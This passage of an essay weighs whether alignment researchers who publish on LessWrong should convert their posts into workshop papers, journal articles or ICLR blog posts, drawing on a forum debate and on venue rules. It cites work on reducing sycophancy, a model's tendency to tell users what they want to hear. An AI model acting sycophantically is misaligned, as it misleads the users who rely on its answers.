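Byrnes was willing to believe that papers had been worth the effort for the people Krueger talked to, but he doubted that almost everyone else was making a mistake by not writing them. He thought that aiming for a machine-learning conference would halve the amount of research some people did and shared with other safety researchers, and that the loss would be greater if it also changed what they worked on. He wanted alignment researchers to work like climate modellers, who spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in their own jargon, and leave writing for the public to people who enjoy it.

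Manheim replied that authors were miscalculating, because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people and authors who count only their own gain will publish too little. This is true, but new research also mostly benefits other people. A researcher who cares only about the field still has to decide whether a readable version of the last result would help it more than the next result.

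A single workshop paper won't halve anybody's research. Rice logged 89 hours on a longer paper, and even that is only about a twentieth of a working year. Somebody who converted half a dozen posts a year into papers of that length would lose far more time, and might get close to Byrnes's figure.

The worry about topics also loses some force because authors usually decide to convert a post after writing it. The prospect of a paper could still influence the next project, for example by favouring questions with an obvious baseline. Byrnes (2024), in *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, worried about academics' intuitive sense of what a good finished paper looks like. He had learned more about motivated reasoning from a popular book than from the psychology literature, and his best sources on social status were blog posts. But he called the essay a "not-terribly-informed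 rant", and these examples come from psychology, which may be a poor guide to a workshop that asks for negative results and position pieces.

### Credentials and hidden mistakes

Byrnes also thought researchers already had too much incentive to collect credentials. He argued that grants, jobs and status come from "legible signs of progress", and that a paper can be such a sign without containing much progress. Academics complain about colleagues who exaggerate their originality, follow fashions and split one result into several papers. Funders who demanded papers would bring the same habits into alignment. Another commenter pointed out that thousands of academics already had to produce such work to keep their funding, and asked what a dozen more would add. Somebody answered that those academics weren't being paid to work on the right things.

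Manheim agreed that people put too much effort into looking productive. But he thought researchers could also easily tell themselves they were making progress when reviewers would quickly find that the work duplicated other work or was half thought through. He added that many forum authors had never written a peer-reviewed paper, so they couldn't judge the trade-off and never developed the skills to change their minds later.

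A reader from outside the community gave a possible example of duplicated work. Some forum authors were developing "semiotic physics", which he understood as applying the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models. He thought the idea was important but said the authors wrote as though nobody had tried it before.

Workshop reviewers might not have caught the earlier work. Interpretability specialists know their own literature but may know little about dynamical systems, and a four-page paper gets only a quick review. The author is more likely to find the earlier work while writing the related-work section. An author could get that part of the benefit from a few days' reading, without submitting anything.

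Krueger's proposal to make funding conditional on papers looks worse now than it did in 2023, because AI agents have made a short paper a weaker signal. The case for converting a particular good post into a paper doesn't depend on that proposal.

### Comments compared with review

One commenter, who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, thought academics should copy the forums, where readers discuss a post in public within days. The commenter called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and said experts discussed journal articles in private, where nobody else could learn from them. According to the commenter, somebody had proposed a system like the forums for neuroscience in about 2003, but the field was too attached to journals to adopt it.

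Turning a post into a paper doesn't slow the author down, because the post stays online and readers can go on commenting while the paper is under review. Whether the effort is wasted depends more on what reviewers would add to the existing comments. If several experts have already gone through the experiments there, a workshop review may add little.

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue announced in 2026, say that online research often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular work. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the uneven response that even well-known forum authors get. They also say that workshops have "poor quality filters".

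### Reaching people without a paper

Byrnes gave his own career as a counterexample. When he joined the discussion, he had been working on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He had no immediate plans to write one, and said the decision wasn't "even a close call".

He instead wrote some posts specifically for neuroscientists, assuming no knowledge of forum jargon. When a post discussed a scientist's work, he sometimes emailed that person for comments before publishing. He also emailed authors questions about their papers, and looked for excuses to contact the handful of neuroscientists whose work mattered most to him. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than would have if he had spent the same time on journal papers. After he read a paper closely, its author sometimes told him that he might be the first to do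 so, apart from the author's collaborators and the referees.

Nobody can check that estimate, but his account shows that an author can reach academics without a paper. Doing so takes more work than posting on LessWrong and waiting for academics to arrive. Manheim thought Byrnes was "very unusually proactive" and that most forum authors would do better if they were as engaged. He also pointed out that Byrnes had a PhD, and that people early in their careers struggle to be taken seriously without some record that others can recognise.

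In the discussion, a commenter in mainstream machine-learning research found LessWrong research often harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in the field. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said they couldn't judge the work, or even call it wrong, because it had too little connection to code and mathematics.

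Byrnes answered that authors could write clearer posts. He argued that they can remove jargon from a post as easily as from a paper, in much less time, and that many machine-learning papers come with a blog post because it is easier to read. He is right about jargon, but clearer writing doesn't help when a reader dismisses an unknown author before starting to read. Even a modest workshop acceptance might help in that case.

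### If the author only wants a preprint

Byrnes suggested that anyone who wanted the style and citability of an academic paper could post one on arXiv and skip peer review. Manheim agreed that this was a good place to start because it brought many of the benefits without the effort of review, though the author would get less feedback.

This objection was strong for main-conference papers, which can go through months of review and several rejections, but it is much weaker for non-archival workshop papers. An author with a decent preprint has already done most of the work, and might need only a few days to cut the text to the page limit, remove the names and submit it.

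Travel may be the larger expense. The Alignment Journal's founders count the cost of attending among the drawbacks of workshops, and an independent researcher may have to pay for flights, a hotel and registration. An author who can't go loses much of the benefit of meeting people. For someone who has a job, doesn't need the credential and wouldn't attend, the preprint alone is probably enough, if arXiv accepts that type of paper.

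Byrnes made the suggestion before arXiv restricted position papers and reviews, so authors of those may no longer have this option.

### Does staying on the forums protect authors from competition?

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing is a good way to build "a moat" around one's research. People who want to work on the subject have to talk to the author, who becomes a gatekeeper, and nobody more skilled comes along to criticise the work or make it obsolete.

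One reader saw no barrier around forum research, since anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access and publish in a more cryptic style. A second reader thought forum authors were more exposed to competition, since somebody could take an idea from LessWrong, publish it formally and receive most of the credit. That reader offered two simpler explanations for why forum authors don't write papers: papers might not be worth the trouble, or authors might exaggerate the trouble because academic formatting and review are boring.

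Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of the authors' behaviour, not accusing them of planning it. The effect is plausible where a post has so much local jargon that only the author's friends can follow it. But boredom seems a much more likely reason people don't write papers. It is also easier to address, now that AI tools can handle most of the formatting.

### Influential work that was never a conventional paper

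A commenter made the strongest claim on Krueger's side, that it is "impossible to be heard in scientific circles" without publishing. The call for papers from the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop shows that this is too strong, at least in interpretability.

Besides the forum posts on causal scrubbing, the organisers cite two long articles that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published on their own website. They name Elhage and colleagues (2021) as a model of how to explain a difficult idea, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) as one of the recent successes they hope authors will build on. They also credit "Rimsky 2023" with reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is probably a forum post too, since Nina Rimsky wrote about the subject there alone before publishing a paper with several co-authors.

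These examples don't show that format is irrelevant. Anthropic's name attracts readers to anything its researchers publish, and Redwood Research, the group behind causal scrubbing, was already well known on the forums. Chan and Nanda were among the workshop's organisers, so the list comes partly from people who read forum posts anyway. It also leaves out every good post that nobody noticed. The organisers cite Nanda's 2023 conference paper on grokking rather than his 2022 post, which suggests researchers prefer to cite a paper when there is one.

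The commenters had a similar argument about Robin Hanson, an economist with about 100 academic publications and 3,000 blog posts. One was certain the blog posts mattered more, because hardly anyone Hanson had influenced could name his first article on prediction markets. But Hanson developed many of his ideas in both papers and blog posts. He has argued that amateurs tend to lose their early lead over academics because they focus less and rely too much on informal conversation with other enthusiasts.

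An unknown author probably shouldn't take much comfort from either case. Good work can become influential without a paper if the right people already read the author's writing. The format matters more for other authors, because it affects whether those people start reading.

### Cheaper and more ambitious alternatives

Leaving the post as it is takes no extra work. In a day or two, the author could add a plain summary, define the jargon and email the post to a few researchers whose work it discusses, as Byrnes does. This won't produce a credential, but it might bring better comments than a workshop's reviewers would, and the author can still turn the post into a paper later.

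The Alignment Journal is a much more demanding option. It began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. If general submissions are still closed, authors can email the editors to ask for an invitation.

The journal's scope excludes a lot of what the interpretability workshops accept. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors will decline, without review, interpretability papers that only report findings about a model's internals. They will also decline benchmarks, and research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. But they want negative results and don't insist on strict novelty, so the journal could suit a careful theoretical post that machine-learning reviewers would find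 hard to categorize.

Authors should get a more thorough review there than at a workshop. The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one possible plan, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, with bonuses for finishing early. One reviewer would also write a short public guide to each accepted paper, covering its strengths, weaknesses and intended readers. The founders tried smaller payments at a 2025 conference, where the first reviews arrived promptly but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards.

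The journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. They can first present a shorter version at a workshop, as long as the journal paper goes well beyond it. Adding omitted proofs or more background isn't enough. Each submission must also be posted under the authors' names on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, though the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept.

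It is too early to say what publication in the new journal will be worth. When an earlier forum post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, proposed a similar journal, several commenters warned that it would have little prestige and might isolate the field from mainstream machine learning. One had heard safety researchers dismiss an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as the place to send work that couldn't get into "a real conference". Another guessed that only about two great papers a year were failing to get into the top AI venues, and wanted to wait until there were more than 20 and senior professors were willing to edit the journal. The new journal's eight senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, which partly answers the last point. When a young researcher applies for jobs in 2027, more employers will still recognise ICML than the new journal.

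Writing for ICLR's blog post track is closer to what forum authors already do than writing a workshop paper. According to ICLR's *Call For Blogposts*, authors submit in Markdown or HTML and can present accepted posts as posters at the main conference. The organisers say they don't want heavily engineered posts that take more than 100 hours. An author could therefore have their work reviewed and meet machine-learning researchers with less work than most conversions need.

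The track bans authors from advertising their own past publications, so an author with a successful result from an earlier post would probably do better at a workshop. But the track accepts research ideas that the author tried without success, so a forum post about a failed experiment might qualify. Authors have to declare a conflict of interest if they write about papers by people they have worked with in the past three years. Submissions for 2026 closed on 7 December 2025, so the 2027 deadline may also fall in early December.
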